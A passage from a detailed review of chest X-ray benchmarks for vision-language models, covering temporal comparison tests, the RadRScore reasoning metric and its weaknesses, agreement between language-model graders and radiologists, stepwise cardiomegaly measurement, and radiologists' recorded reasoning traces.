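Labels from reports can appear more consistent than this. For a much larger training set of 282,214 examples, Prakash and colleagues used MedGemma-27B to compare the reports on the two films and assign one of the same five labels. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned the same label 80.1% of the time (κ = 0.71). But both models read the same words, written by a radiologist who had already decided whether the finding had changed. Their agreement shows that the wording was usually clear, but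 it doesn't show that another radiologist would have made the same decision.

### When "worse" is usually the right answer

Prakash and colleagues also tested models on MS-CXR-T, the source of RadRBench-CXR's temporal questions, and on Chest ImaGenome, another set of film pairs drawn from MIMIC-CXR. They removed pairs that overlapped with their own training data, which left 339 from MS-CXR-T. Of these, 51 were improved, 124 stable and 164 worse, so a program that always answered "worse" would score 48.4%.

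| Test set | Improved, stable, worse | Best constant answer | Five models without extra training | Prog-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR-T | 51, 124, 164 | "Worse": 48.4% | 36.6–49.0% | 54.9% |
| Chest ImaGenome | 50, 184, 114 | "Stable": 52.9% | 27.3–40.5% | 63.2% |

The five models in the fourth column match images with text and can't hold a conversation or write an explanation. Each turns the pair of films into a list of numbers, does the same for sentences such as "edema is worsening", and selects the sentence whose numbers are closest. Two were built for single images, so for those the researchers used the difference between the numbers for the two films. The results are weak evidence of how chat models such as GPT-5.2 would do.

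TILA, the best of the five models, got 166 pairs right on MS-CXR-T, two more than a program that always answered "worse". Macro F1 is a useful check on accuracy here because it weights the three answers equally. Always answering "worse" gives a macro F1 of about 0.22, and choosing among the three answers at random gives about 0.32. The five models scored between 0.33 and 0.42, so the weakest was close to random, while TILA had some ability to tell the categories apart.

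The models' main fault was rarely answering "stable". On CheXTemporal, BioViL-T gave that answer for 111 cases, although it was correct for 509. This lowers accuracy only a little on MS-CXR-T, where "worse" is the most common answer, but a lot on Chest ImaGenome, where more than half the pairs are stable. BioViL-T's accuracy was 48.7% on MS-CXR-T and 40.5% on Chest ImaGenome.

Some of this bias may come from the test's design. It used 37 phrases to represent the five categories, with 14 for "worse" ("bigger", "growing", "increased" and so on) but only three for "stable". Because the closest phrase determines the answer, "worse" had more chances to be chosen. Repeating the test with the same number of phrases for every category would show how much this contributed to the bias.

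Prog-JEPA, the researchers' own model, also matches films with text, but they trained it on the labels from reports. It did better than giving the same answer every time on both test sets, and got 22 more pairs right on MS-CXR-T. On the CheXTemporal cases with a single label, it scored 48.1%, compared with 41.1% for always answering "stable". It was still poor at showing where a change had occurred. Its maps of the relevant area scored 0.540 against the physicians' boxes, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.672 for findings that had worsened.

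The mix of answers in MS-CXR-T also casts doubt on one of the RadRBench-CXR scores. If the 62 or so questions behind that score have the same mix as these 339 pairs, a model that always answered "worsening" would get 30 of them right, which is exactly DeepSeek-VL-7B's score. This may be a coincidence. Either a count of how often DeepSeek-VL-7B gave each answer or its accuracy on each of the three categories would show whether it is.

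### Five visits instead of two

Hospital patients often have many films, and a doctor may want to know when an effusion first appeared or whether it came back after treatment. *MI-CXR* (Cho, Han and Do, 2026) tests this with 5,311 multiple-choice questions about sequences of five visits. The films come from MIMIC-CXR, and the time between visits ranges from hours to years. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%. The answers come from existing annotations of the radiologists' reports, so they share the weaknesses of other labels taken from reports.

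Suppose a patient's five films show no effusion, no effusion, a small effusion, a larger one and then none. There are three kinds of question:

- When did something happen? The effusion appeared between the second and third visits and resolved between the fourth and fifth.
- Which change took place between two consecutive visits? The options describe changes at different points in the sequence, and the model has to find the one that matches the films.
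- What was the overall course? The effusion appeared, grew and then resolved.

Cho and colleagues tested 14 VLMs, which averaged 29.3%. The best was an open general model, InternVL3.5-38B, at 41.8%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 41.1%. The four medical models scored between 22% and 30%. None of the 14 is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current models can do.

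The researchers then made the second kind of question easier by naming the two visits to compare.

| Model | All questions | Model must find the interval | Question names the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 41.8% | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 43.8% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 38.7% | 45.7% | 74.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 29.9% | 42.9% | 70.5% |
| Lingshu-32B | 24.7% | 16.7% | 70.5% |
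| DeepSeek-VL-16B | 18.1% | 18.6% | 28.4% |

Most models did much better on the easier questions, which name the interval. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, rose from below chance to 70.5%. The easier questions are a separate set, so naming the interval may not explain the whole gain. All 14 published scores on that set are consistent with it having 183 questions. If so, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's score of 76.5% is about 70% to 83%.

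Cho and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in combining evidence over time, though they also have trouble detecting it. This is supported by a second experiment, in which the models first described the change between each pair of consecutive visits, then answered the original question from those descriptions alone. Scores rose for every model that could follow the procedure. In a typical failure, a model described an abnormality as appearing in several intervals and then couldn't determine which came first.

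But errors in reading the films could account for more of the low scores than the researchers suggest. GPT-5.2 judged a single interval correctly 76.5% of the time when the question named it. A model with that accuracy on every interval would judge all four correctly only 34% of the time, if its errors were independent. So a model with moderate accuracy on two films can fail on five without any special weakness in reasoning about time. The 34% isn't a predicted score, because some questions don't require all four intervals and a model can sometimes eliminate options. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the models correct descriptions of every interval and see how many errors remained.

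### Describing a change in words

*ELTLM* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELTLM-Bench, a benchmark of 913 questions about sequences of films from MIMIC-CXR. The questions are open, so a model can't answer them by eliminating options. GPT-4o-mini drafted 1,247 questions and answers from the reports, and three radiologists rejected 334 of them, including 124 that a reader could answer without comparing films.

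Of the remaining questions, 694 test perception, such as how a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung has changed in size. The other 219 test what the researchers call reasoning, such as whether the patient's pneumonia has improved or what treatment should come next. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers, giving each a 0 or 1 for accuracy (no major factual errors) and a 0 or 1 for completeness (covering the main points of the reference answer).

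| Model | Perception: accurate | Perception: complete | Reasoning: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 27.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.6% | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 24.7% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 4.2% | 36.8% | 35.0% |

GPT-5 was more than twice as accurate as any other model on perception, but it was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. MedGemma-4B's descriptions were the most complete but among the least accurate. The grading rules allow this. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an answer that describes a nonexistent massive effusion still counts as complete because it discusses each film and the course of the pneumonia. A high completeness score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected the changes.

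Every model was more accurate on reasoning than on perception, which is surprising because a doctor has to see a change before deciding what it means. The wording of the questions may explain this. One sample question about a treatment plan already describes the change ("Based on the worsening pleural effusion and new consolidation"), so a model with medical knowledge could give a sensible answer without using the films. The perception scores are therefore the better measure of temporal comparison.

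Hu and colleagues also replaced the films with GPT-5's written descriptions of them and its summary of the whole sequence. Most models did better with the text than with the films. This suggests that their difficulty was largely in interpreting the images, but the summary also gave them part of the comparison. Longer sequences didn't reduce accuracy, and GPT-5's rose from about 34% with two films to 51% with five. However, the questions about longer sequences concern different patients and may be easier for other reasons.

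### Changing the order of the films

If a model compares two films, reversing their order should reverse its answer. For example, an effusion it described as larger should now be described as smaller. A model that ignores the films and answers "improved" by default will give the same answer either way. Reversing the order is therefore an easy test that needs no new labels, although "stable" remains correct in either order.

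Hu and colleagues shuffled the films but gave each one a date and told the models to follow the dates, so the right answer stayed the same. GPT-5 scored about 28%, and the other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 15%. The researchers call this a collapse and conclude that models rely on the order of the images instead of understanding the dates. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-4o, which may have had little accuracy to lose, because its original scores on the two kinds of question average out to about 14% over the whole benchmark. GPT-5's fall is stronger evidence, since its overall accuracy had been about 43%.

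In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on patients with at least two films, using 100 cases for each order. They compared MedGemma 1.5 with CheXthought-VLM, a model they had trained on radiologists' spoken reasoning about films from the same hospital.

| Order of the films | CheXthought-VLM (95% interval) | MedGemma 1.5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% (89–98%) | 59% (49–68%) |
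| Reversed | 87% (79–92%) | 24% (17–33%) |
| Random | 80% (71–87%) | 43% (34–53%) |

The scores measure how often each model correctly described the course of the disease. Sharma and colleagues take them as evidence that CheXthought-VLM's answers are based on what is visible on the films, rather than on an assumption that the films are in chronological order. MedGemma's fall from 59% to 24% suggests that it depended on the order. But it also mentioned a comparison between films in only 42% of its responses, against 90% for CheXthought-VLM, so in some of its failures it may have described only one film.

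CheXthought-VLM's result is harder to interpret, because the researchers don't say which answer counts as correct when the films are reversed. If the correct answer is the change in the order shown, a model that compares the films accurately should do equally well in every order. If it is the patient's actual course, the model would have to work out which film came first, which is often impossible without dates because a growing effusion shown in reverse can look just like a shrinking one.

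A model could also score well in every order by always answering "stable". In the reasoning that Sharma and colleagues collected, radiologists classified findings as stable 85,534 times, worsened 9,562 times and improved 7,691 times. If the test cases had a similar mix, a model that called everything stable would be right about 83% of the time, close to CheXthought-VLM's 87% and 80%. CheXthought-VLM scored 95% on correctly ordered films, so it probably does more than repeat one answer. Scoring only the patients whose findings had changed would remove this ambiguity, because "stable" would then always be wrong.

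## Scoring a reasoning trace against the radiology report

A model can correctly answer that an effusion has worsened but give a wrong reason. Accuracy measures only the answer, so Fan and colleagues also grade the reasoning trace. Their measure, RadRScore, compares the trace with the radiologist's report and with a reference trace that GPT-4o derived from that report.

### How RadRScore works

GPT-4o first extracts the observations from all three texts. An observation is one statement about the film, such as "the heart is enlarged" or "there is no pneumothorax". GPT-4o then matches the observations by meaning, so "fluid at both lung bases" can match "bilateral pleural effusions". The matches give three ratios:

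factuality = correct observations in the trace / all observations in the trace

completeness = reference observations that appear in the trace / all reference observations

effectiveness = observations in the trace that match the reference / all observations in the trace

RadRScore = (factuality + completeness + effectiveness) / 3

An observation counts as correct if the report supports it, or if it describes something as normal and the report doesn't mention it, because radiologists often leave out normal findings. Completeness and effectiveness work like sensitivity and positive predictive value, with the reference trace as the standard. None of the three ratios takes the answer into account, so effectiveness, despite its name, doesn't measure whether the reasoning leads to the right one.

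Suppose the question is whether today's film of the invented 72-year-old patient shows edema. A model's trace has five observations, and the reference trace has four: an enlarged heart, fine lines at the edges of the lungs, effusions on both sides and no consolidation.

| Observation in the model's trace | Compared with the report | In the reference trace? |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is enlarged | Supported | Yes |
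| There is an effusion on each side | Supported | Yes |
| There is no pneumothorax | Supported | No |
| The ribs are intact | Not mentioned, counts as correct | No |
| There is consolidation at the right base | Contradicted | No |

Four of the trace's five observations are correct, so factuality is 0.80. The trace includes two of the four reference observations, so completeness is 0.50. Those two make up two-fifths of the trace's observations, so effectiveness is 0.40. The mean of the three scores is 0.57.

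Like F1, RadRScore does not account for clinical importance. The model left out the fine lines, the most direct sign of edema in the report, but this lowers the score only as much as leaving out any other reference observation.

Now suppose the model adds five more normal observations that the report doesn't mention, such as a central windpipe and an intact spine. Factuality rises to 0.90, because nine of the ten observations are correct. Effectiveness falls to 0.20 and completeness stays at 0.50, so the mean drops to 0.53.

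Padding lowers the score of this trace but can raise the score of a worse one. Each extra observation of this kind increases the mean whenever factuality and effectiveness add up to less than 1. If only two of the original five observations had been correct and only one had matched the reference, the same padding would have raised the mean from 0.28 to 0.35. A program could write a trace of nothing but unmentioned normal observations without access to the film, and that trace would score 1 for factuality and 0 for the other two ratios, a mean of 0.33.

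RadRScore can also reward false statements, because it treats findings the report doesn't mention as normal. Kobayashi and colleagues found that some CheXpert films show an effusion that the report omits. For such a film, RadRScore would count "no effusion" in a trace as correct.

### The reasoning scores on RadRBench-CXR

Fan and colleagues built ChestX-Reasoner by further training Qwen2VL-7B, a general-purpose model. The last row of this table shows Qwen2VL-7B's results before that training.

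| Model | RadRScore |
|---|---|
| ChestX-Reasoner | 0.531 |
| GPT-4o | 0.472 |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 0.349 |

Qwen2VL-7B scored 0.349, only slightly above the 0.33 that a fixed list of normal findings not mentioned in the report could earn. Its traces may not have been lists like that, but such a score is weak evidence that a model has described the X-ray it was given.

High factuality often went with low completeness. On yes-or-no questions, for example, factuality was 0.682 and completeness was 0.240, so about two-thirds of the observations in the traces were correct, but the traces covered only about a quarter of the reference observations. Low completeness doesn't necessarily mean bad reasoning, because one or two observations can settle a yes-or-no question. The reference trace includes everything that GPT-4o's plan called for and the report could supply. A radiologist who saw fluid in both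 costophrenic angles would answer a question about effusion without discussing the heart.

Models rank differently by RadRScore than by accuracy. GPT-4o was 18 to 29 percentage points less accurate than ChestX-Reasoner on the three types of diagnosis question, but its RadRScore was only 0.059 lower. CheXagent had competitive accuracy but a RadRScore close to zero, probably because it gives short answers with little or no explanation, which leaves GPT-4o almost nothing to extract. A model that reads films well can therefore score near zero if it doesn't explain its answers.

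### What the process reward added

ChestX-Reasoner's extra training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce reference answers and traces. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own outputs and received a higher reward for better ones. Part of the reward depended on the answer, and another part, the *process reward*, depended on the trace.

Fan and colleagues measured the process reward's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. RadRScore was 0.512 without the process reward and 0.525 with it. This gain of 0.013 is less than a tenth of the difference between Qwen2VL-7B and ChestX-Reasoner, so most of the improvement must have come from the other parts of the training, which included imitating tens of thousands of reference traces.

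The gain is also small compared with the likely sampling error. If RadRScore had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the 95% confidence interval for a mean over 1,000 questions would be about ±0.012. Both versions answered the same questions, so comparing their scores on each question would give a more precise estimate of the gain.

Even a larger gain would be hard to interpret, since the process reward is the benchmark's own factuality score. The same problem arises with RaTEScore on the anomaly detection questions. Training on factuality may teach a model to interpret images more accurately, or just to write safe statements. As long as a trace contains one error, adding an unmentioned normal observation raises its factuality, and the ratio does not penalise irrelevance. The benchmark's other two ratios could help detect such padding, which would raise factuality while lowering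 effectiveness. If factuality alone changed, a gain of 0.013 in the mean of the three ratios would correspond to 0.039 in factuality.

### One reference trace, several valid routes

A radiologist can often reach the same diagnosis in more than one way. In the edema example, the reference trace relies mainly on positive signs, such as the enlarged heart and the fine lines. Another reader might rule out consolidation, a collapsed lobe and a mass, and conclude that fluid is the most likely reason the lungs look white. All three observations count as correct, but only the absence of consolidation is in the reference trace. This second trace therefore scores 1 for factuality, 0.25 for completeness and 0.33 for effectiveness. Its mean is 0.53, lower than the 0.57 for the trace with the invented consolidation.

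Factuality partly protects against this problem because it compares the trace with the report and gives full credit to any line of reasoning the report supports, but it makes up only a third of the score. Researchers could reduce the problem further by writing several reference traces for each question and scoring the model's trace against the closest one.

Agreement with the report also doesn't show whether the trace affected the answer. A model that guesses "yes" and then writes observations that usually accompany a yes will get a high RadRScore if they happen to be true of the patient. The score can be high even when the trace contradicts the answer.

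*Teach-to-Reason* (2026) uses a prompt in which a grader receives a chest X-ray question, the report, the correct answer and one trace, and decides whether the trace is acceptable. A trace fails if it doesn't support the correct answer, conflicts strongly with the report or shows explicit signs that the model had already seen the answer and reasoned backwards from it. This catches contradictions that RadRScore would miss. However, the grader can detect backward reasoning only when the trace contains such signs, so a fluent trace that a model wrote to justify a guess would pass. To learn whether the answer depends on the trace, researchers have to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

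### GPT-4o as author, grader and contestant

GPT-4o wrote the reference traces, grades the models' traces and is one of the models being compared. Because it wrote the references, any model whose traces include similar content to GPT-4o's has an advantage. GPT-4o could also have an advantage in the grading if it tends to accept statements phrased in its own way.

GPT-4o scored below ChestX-Reasoner despite both advantages, so they can't explain that result. But ChestX-Reasoner shared the first advantage because it was trained on reasoning that GPT-4o had written, while Qwen2VL-7B had neither. The gap between the top two models and the rest may therefore be partly due to style.

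Fan and colleagues' best answer to such doubts is that radiologists rated the benchmark's material highly. The ratings make it less likely that the reference traces are medically wrong, but they don't show that a different, equally good trace would be scored fairly, or that GPT-4o matches observations as a radiologist would.

Some evidence from brain imaging suggests that the choice of grader matters. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on series of brain MRI scans and used GPT-4o to grade the written answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded a sample of the same answers. GPT-4o passed 17 of 52 answers (32.7%) by GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, while each of the other graders passed eight (15.4%). The three graders were closer to one another on answers by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

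The pattern is consistent with GPT-4o giving higher scores to a related model, although 52 answers are too few to be sure. GPT-4o might instead be scoring GPT-5.4 higher for some feature of its style unrelated to their shared origin. On RadRBench-CXR, GPT-4o grades its own traces rather than a successor's, so any such effect could be stronger there. Regrading the same traces with a model from another company would be an easy way to check.

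### How well language-model graders agree with doctors

A second grader can't settle the disagreements it reveals, so Lan and colleagues also asked two board-certified neuroradiologists to grade 60 reasoning steps, half written by GPT-5.4 and half by Qwen3-VL-30B. The radiologists worked independently and didn't see GPT-4o's grades. They marked whether each step contained a critical error, such as the wrong side of the brain or the wrong direction of change. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

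| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a critical error, according to the radiologist | 31 | 28 |
| Of these, also flagged by GPT-4o | 15 | 15 |
| Of these, missed by GPT-4o | 16 | 13 |
| Steps flagged only by GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o raised no false alarms, but it missed about half of the serious errors. The two radiologists agreed on 53 of the 60 steps, so disagreement between them doesn't explain the missed errors. The first radiologist regraded the steps after the team had finalised the rules, which may have improved the agreement. GPT-4o did better at rating overall quality from 1 to 5. Its weighted κ with the two radiologists was 0.74 and 0.65, compared with 0.82 between the radiologists.

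If GPT-4o were equally lenient with chest X-ray traces and accepted half of all false observations, the models' factuality scores would be too high and too close together. Two models with true factuality of 0.80 and 0.60 would score 0.90 and 0.80, halving the gap between them.

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) found better agreement in a study of medical questions with images. A language model and one medical student judged 355 reasoning steps and agreed on 84.8% of them (κ = 0.709). But the student would presumably miss some errors that a radiologist would catch. If the language model missed the same errors, the agreement rate would overstate how accurately it judges reasoning.

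Graders are especially weak at handling omissions. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 plant one to three errors in radiology reports on many parts of the body. Other language models then compared the altered reports with the originals. These graders found most of the invented findings but counted too few omissions when a report had more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and the instructions from GREEN, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between planted and detected errors was 0.91 for invented findings and 0.75 for omissions. Kendall's τ depends on how often two sets of scores put a pair of reports in the same order, and it tends to be lower than other correlations.

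Planted errors are probably easier to count than real ones. On chest X-ray reports in which radiologists had marked the errors, the graders' counts correlated with the radiologists' counts at only 0.52–0.59 for the same two types of error. Most graders overcounted errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more than six. Xu and colleagues, who collected those reports, compared different reports on the same film and found no clear correlation between GREEN's score and the number of invented findings (−0.082, with a confidence interval that included zero).

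These results matter for RadRScore because all three of its ratios depend on counts. GPT-4o looks for matches instead of errors, but a reference observation without a match is an omission. If GPT-4o matched observations too readily, completeness would be too high. Errors in splitting the text into observations would also affect the scores. For example, counting "small effusions on both sides" as two observations instead of one would change the denominator of factuality and effectiveness, even if every match were right.

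How good a grader appears also depends on what the human experts were asked to do. Bologna and colleagues compared adding up the errors GPT-4.1 mini found with asking it directly for an overall score.

| What the radiologists provided | Correlation with the error count | Correlation with the direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors in chest X-ray reports | 0.561 | 0.371 |
| A mark from 0 to 5 for reports on many body parts | 0.197 | 0.447 |

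The error count did better when the radiologists had counted errors, and the direct score did better when they had given a mark. RadRScore is built from counts, so it might agree well with radiologists who ticked off observations and poorly with those who judged the reasoning as a whole. The results can also change with the test reports. CRIMSON did about as well as GREEN on ReXVal, but on the chest X-ray reports in this comparison its correlations were only 0.20–0.26, lower than GREEN's with every grader.

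A newer model or more reasoning doesn't reliably make a better grader. With GREEN's instructions on the mixed reports, GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.420, while the later GPT-5 ranged from 0.333 to 0.367 depending on how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.449 at low reasoning to 0.200 at high. GPT-5.6 Luna improved slightly, from 0.347 to 0.373.

A written explanation also does not prove that a grade is sound. *RadReason* trains a grader to count six types of error and explain its counts, with separate rewards for the counts and the explanation. A program awards the explanation reward by checking only that the text addresses all six types, not that what it says about them is true.

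Training a grader on radiologists' marks can improve it, but the improvement may not carry over to other texts. When Bologna and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 1,500 marked report passages, its correlation on similar passages reached 0.578, higher than any other grader they tried. On the chest X-ray reports with counted errors, its correlation was only 0.185. Reasoning traces differ from both kinds of report, so a grader that does well on reports still needs checking against radiologists' grades of traces.

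## Checking the steps against measurements and radiologists' own reasoning

A radiologist's report records what the film shows but not how the radiologist worked it out, so it is hard to use as a standard for judging a model's reasoning. Researchers have instead asked models for each step of a diagnosis and checked the steps against measurements of the film, or recorded radiologists explaining their reasoning as they read.

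### Cardiomegaly in four steps

*CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides a diagnosis into steps and tests each one with a multiple-choice question. It has 1,200 cases from MIMIC-CXR, 100 for each of 12 tasks. Eight tasks concern the size, shape or position of structures such as the heart, aorta and windpipe. The other four concern the quality of the film, such as whether the patient took a deep enough breath. Software outlined the anatomy and computed the reference answers, and a clinician checked the outlines for every case.

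For cardiomegaly, a model has to choose the right criterion, identify the heart and the chest, compute the cardiothoracic ratio and apply the threshold. Suppose that on today's film of the invented 72-year-old patient, the edges of the heart are 820 and 1,980 pixels from the left side of the image, and the inner edges of the ribs are at 400 and 2,400 pixels where the chest is widest. The ratio is

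(1,980 − 820) / (2,400 − 400) = 1,160 / 2,000 = 0.58

This is a PA film, so the threshold is 0.50 and the heart is enlarged.

The test first asks the model the diagnostic question, which it can answer with yes, no or "I don't know". If it answers yes or no, it takes Path 1 and has to supply the steps behind its answer. If it answers "I don't know", it takes Path 2, which guides it through the steps.

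| Step | Path 1: without guidance | Path 2: with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Choose the cardiothoracic ratio from a list | Not tested |
| Anatomy | Choose the highlighted images that the criterion requires | Choose the image that shows a named structure, such as the heart |
| Measurement | Choose the range that contains the ratio | Compute the ratio from coordinates marked on the film, then choose the range |
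| Decision | Apply the 0.50 threshold from memory | Apply a threshold stated in the question |

A wrong answer at any step ends the test for that case. Some Path 1 questions leave out the correct option at first, so the model has to request new options instead of picking the least bad one. A model that completes Path 2 then gets a new patient's case without guidance, to test whether it can apply the method.

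Measured reference answers depend on how the software defines a measurement. Lee and colleagues divide the greatest width of the heart by the greatest width of the chest. *X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures the chest at the level where the heart is widest, which may not be the chest's widest point. If a heart is 970 pixels wide and the chest is 2,000 pixels wide at its widest but 1,900 at the level of the heart, the ratio is 0.49 (normal) by Lee and colleagues' method and 0.51 (enlarged) by Wang and colleagues'.

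X-Ragent withholds its measurements when a film isn't a standard PA view or the outlines look unreliable. On one such film, the software would otherwise have returned a ratio of 1.79, which would mean the heart was wider than the chest.

### Where the models fail

The first version of CXReasonBench tested 10 models, and the revised version tests 12. This table shows six of them.

| Model | Path 1: average steps passed, out of 4 | Path 1: completion score | Path 2: average steps passed, out of 3 | Path 2: completion score |
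|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.96 | 17.0 | 2.62 | 55.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.40 | 12.8 | 1.75 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.15 | 8.3 | 0.99 | 19.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.69 | 3.3 | 0.84 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.67 | 2.3 | 1.20 | 28.5 |
| RadVLM | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues lower a completion score when it comes from few attempts, so the scores aren't plain percentages. By their formula, a model that succeeded in its only attempt would score 36, and one that succeeded in all of 100 attempts would score 96. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results are more useful for showing where models have difficulty than for judging current systems.

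The models often chose the right criterion but couldn't identify the anatomy it required. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the 12, scored 75 on this step for cardiomegaly, where the heart and chest are easy to see, but 48 for a displaced windpipe, which a reader has to judge against an imaginary line down the middle of the spine. This fits the models' trouble with outlines in CheXpercept.

At the measurement step, Gemini-2.5-Pro often skipped the calculation and estimated by eye, writing in one case that the heart was roughly 44–46% of the width of the chest. It did the calculation in Path 2, where coordinates were marked on the film. Lee and colleagues conclude that models rely on visual cues and shortcuts instead of applying diagnostic criteria.

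Estimating the ratio by eye is a rough way of applying the right criterion, so "shortcut" seems too harsh a word for it. Lee and colleagues point out that doctors have traditionally judged an enlarged aorta by eye too. The measurement question is also much harder than the diagnosis because its options are narrow ranges, such as 0.50–0.52. On a chest 2,000 pixels wide, a range of 0.02 is only 40 pixels. A model that estimated the invented patient's ratio as 0.53 instead of 0.58 would diagnose cardiomegaly correctly but fail the measurement step. Failing Path 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model guessed the diagnosis, although completing it is good evidence that the model can apply the criterion precisely.

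Guidance on one case seldom helped with the next. After completing Path 2, only Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B finished any new cases, while Gemini-2.5-Pro finished none. However, Lee and colleagues chose new cases that each model had already failed to complete or had answered with "I don't know", so low scores were likely.

Because the method works only for findings with a geometric definition, CXReasonBench covers just one of the six that recur in the benchmarks, cardiomegaly.

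### Recording radiologists as they read

Recorded reasoning can cover any finding a radiologist can describe. For CheXthought, Sharma and colleagues collected 103,592 spoken reasoning traces on 50,312 chest X-rays, using 501 readers from 71 countries. Sharma and colleagues call them all radiologists, but 279 were residents or fellows, and these trainees produced about two-thirds of the traces.

The readers viewed each film in a web browser and talked through their reasoning while dragging the cursor over the areas they were discussing. Software transcribed the speech and linked each part of it to the marked areas, and the readers corrected the transcript before submitting it. A suggested structure prompted them to mention observations, possible diagnoses and doubts. The median reasoning trace was 117 words and took 5.3 minutes.

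The cursor shows where a reader chose to point, which isn't always where they looked. Speech doesn't always reflect how a reader reached a finding either, since a radiologist may recognise an effusion at a glance and only then explain it by describing the costophrenic angle. The traces are still closer to a radiologist's thinking than the reasoning GPT-4o derived from reports for RadRBench-CXR, because each comes from a person who was looking at the film.

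Radiologists' reasoning traces also vary a great deal. Two readers' traces for the same film averaged only 0.35 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1. Some of this variation reflects different conclusions, since agreement between readers was high for effusion (κ = 0.90) but low for pneumonia (κ = 0.30). The rest comes from differences in order, detail and wording. A benchmark that compares a model's trace with a single reference, as RadRScore does, would penalise many of these radiologists too.

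Grading the traces against the original reports would also penalize them for omissions. They mentioned 82.5% of the effusions in the reports, but only 55.4% of the pneumothoraces and 41.9% of the consolidations.

### Human and model traces compared

Sharma and colleagues compared these traces with those of models on 300 chosen films, half of them normal. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5 wrote traces in the same suggested structure. Three senior radiologists who hadn't contributed to the dataset then rated all the traces from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

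| | Human readers | GPT-5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Reasoning supports the conclusion | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factually correct | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Locations correct | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The human traces were better on every measure, and the largest gaps for GPT-5.2 and Claude were in location. Both models scored lower on location when the film was abnormal than when it was normal. GPT-5.2 fell from 4.20 to 3.42, and Claude from 4.07 to 2.96. The models' reasoning supported their conclusions fairly well but was less convincing as a description of the film.

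The comparison may have favoured the humans. When information such as the patient's history or earlier films was available, the readers referred to it in 55% of their traces, but Sharma and colleagues mention giving the models only the images. Raters may also have recognised transcribed speech by its style, even with the names removed.

### Training on human traces

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether human traces make better training material. They trained four versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the same films, one each with radiology reports, traces by GPT-5.2, human traces, and human traces with the marked regions. They tested the models on 600 films from two other collections, MIMIC-CXR and the National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14.

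| Training material | Accuracy (95% interval) | On normal films | On abnormal films |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.3% (36–44%) | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.2's traces | 25.0% (22–28%) | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| Reports | 50.5% (46–55%) | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| Human traces | 52.3% (48–56%) | 55.7% | 49.0% |
| Human traces and marked regions | 62.7% (59–66%) | 71.0% | 54.3% |

Half of the test films were normal, so a program that called every film normal would score 50%. Only the version trained with marked regions scored clearly higher than that. MedGemma 1.5, which had none of this training, scored 58.5%, but this was not significantly lower than that version's score.

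Training on human traces worked far better than training on GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2 appears to have written its traces from the images alone, and the raters had already found errors in such traces. The difference may therefore be due more to wrong findings in GPT-5.2's traces than to any advantage of human reasoning. It may not hold for synthetic traces based on reports, like those in RadRBench-CXR.

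Reports are a better comparison because they also come from radiologists, and human traces had almost no advantage over them. Human traces led by 6.6 percentage points on ChestX-ray14 but trailed by 3.0 on MIMIC-CXR, for an overall lead of 1.8. Training on human traces did improve the written reasoning. On a scale of 1 to 5, radiologists rated the factual accuracy of the resulting model's traces at 4.69 and 4.36 on the two collections, compared with 3.05 and 3.65 for the model trained on GPT-5.2's traces.

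Adding the marked regions produced most of the improvement in accuracy, mainly by reducing false alarms. On MIMIC-CXR, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.7% for normal films but only from 45.3% to 49.3% for abnormal ones. On ChestX-ray14, the marked regions made little difference overall.

Information about where radiologists look can also help a model without any training. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues described a typical search path in the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had initially identified none of the labelled findings on some abnormal films. It recovered 70% of these films when the path stayed in a small central area, compared with 12% when the prompt listed random points. On normal films that the model had already read correctly, the paths led it to report some findings that weren't there.

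### Does writing out the reasoning improve the answer?

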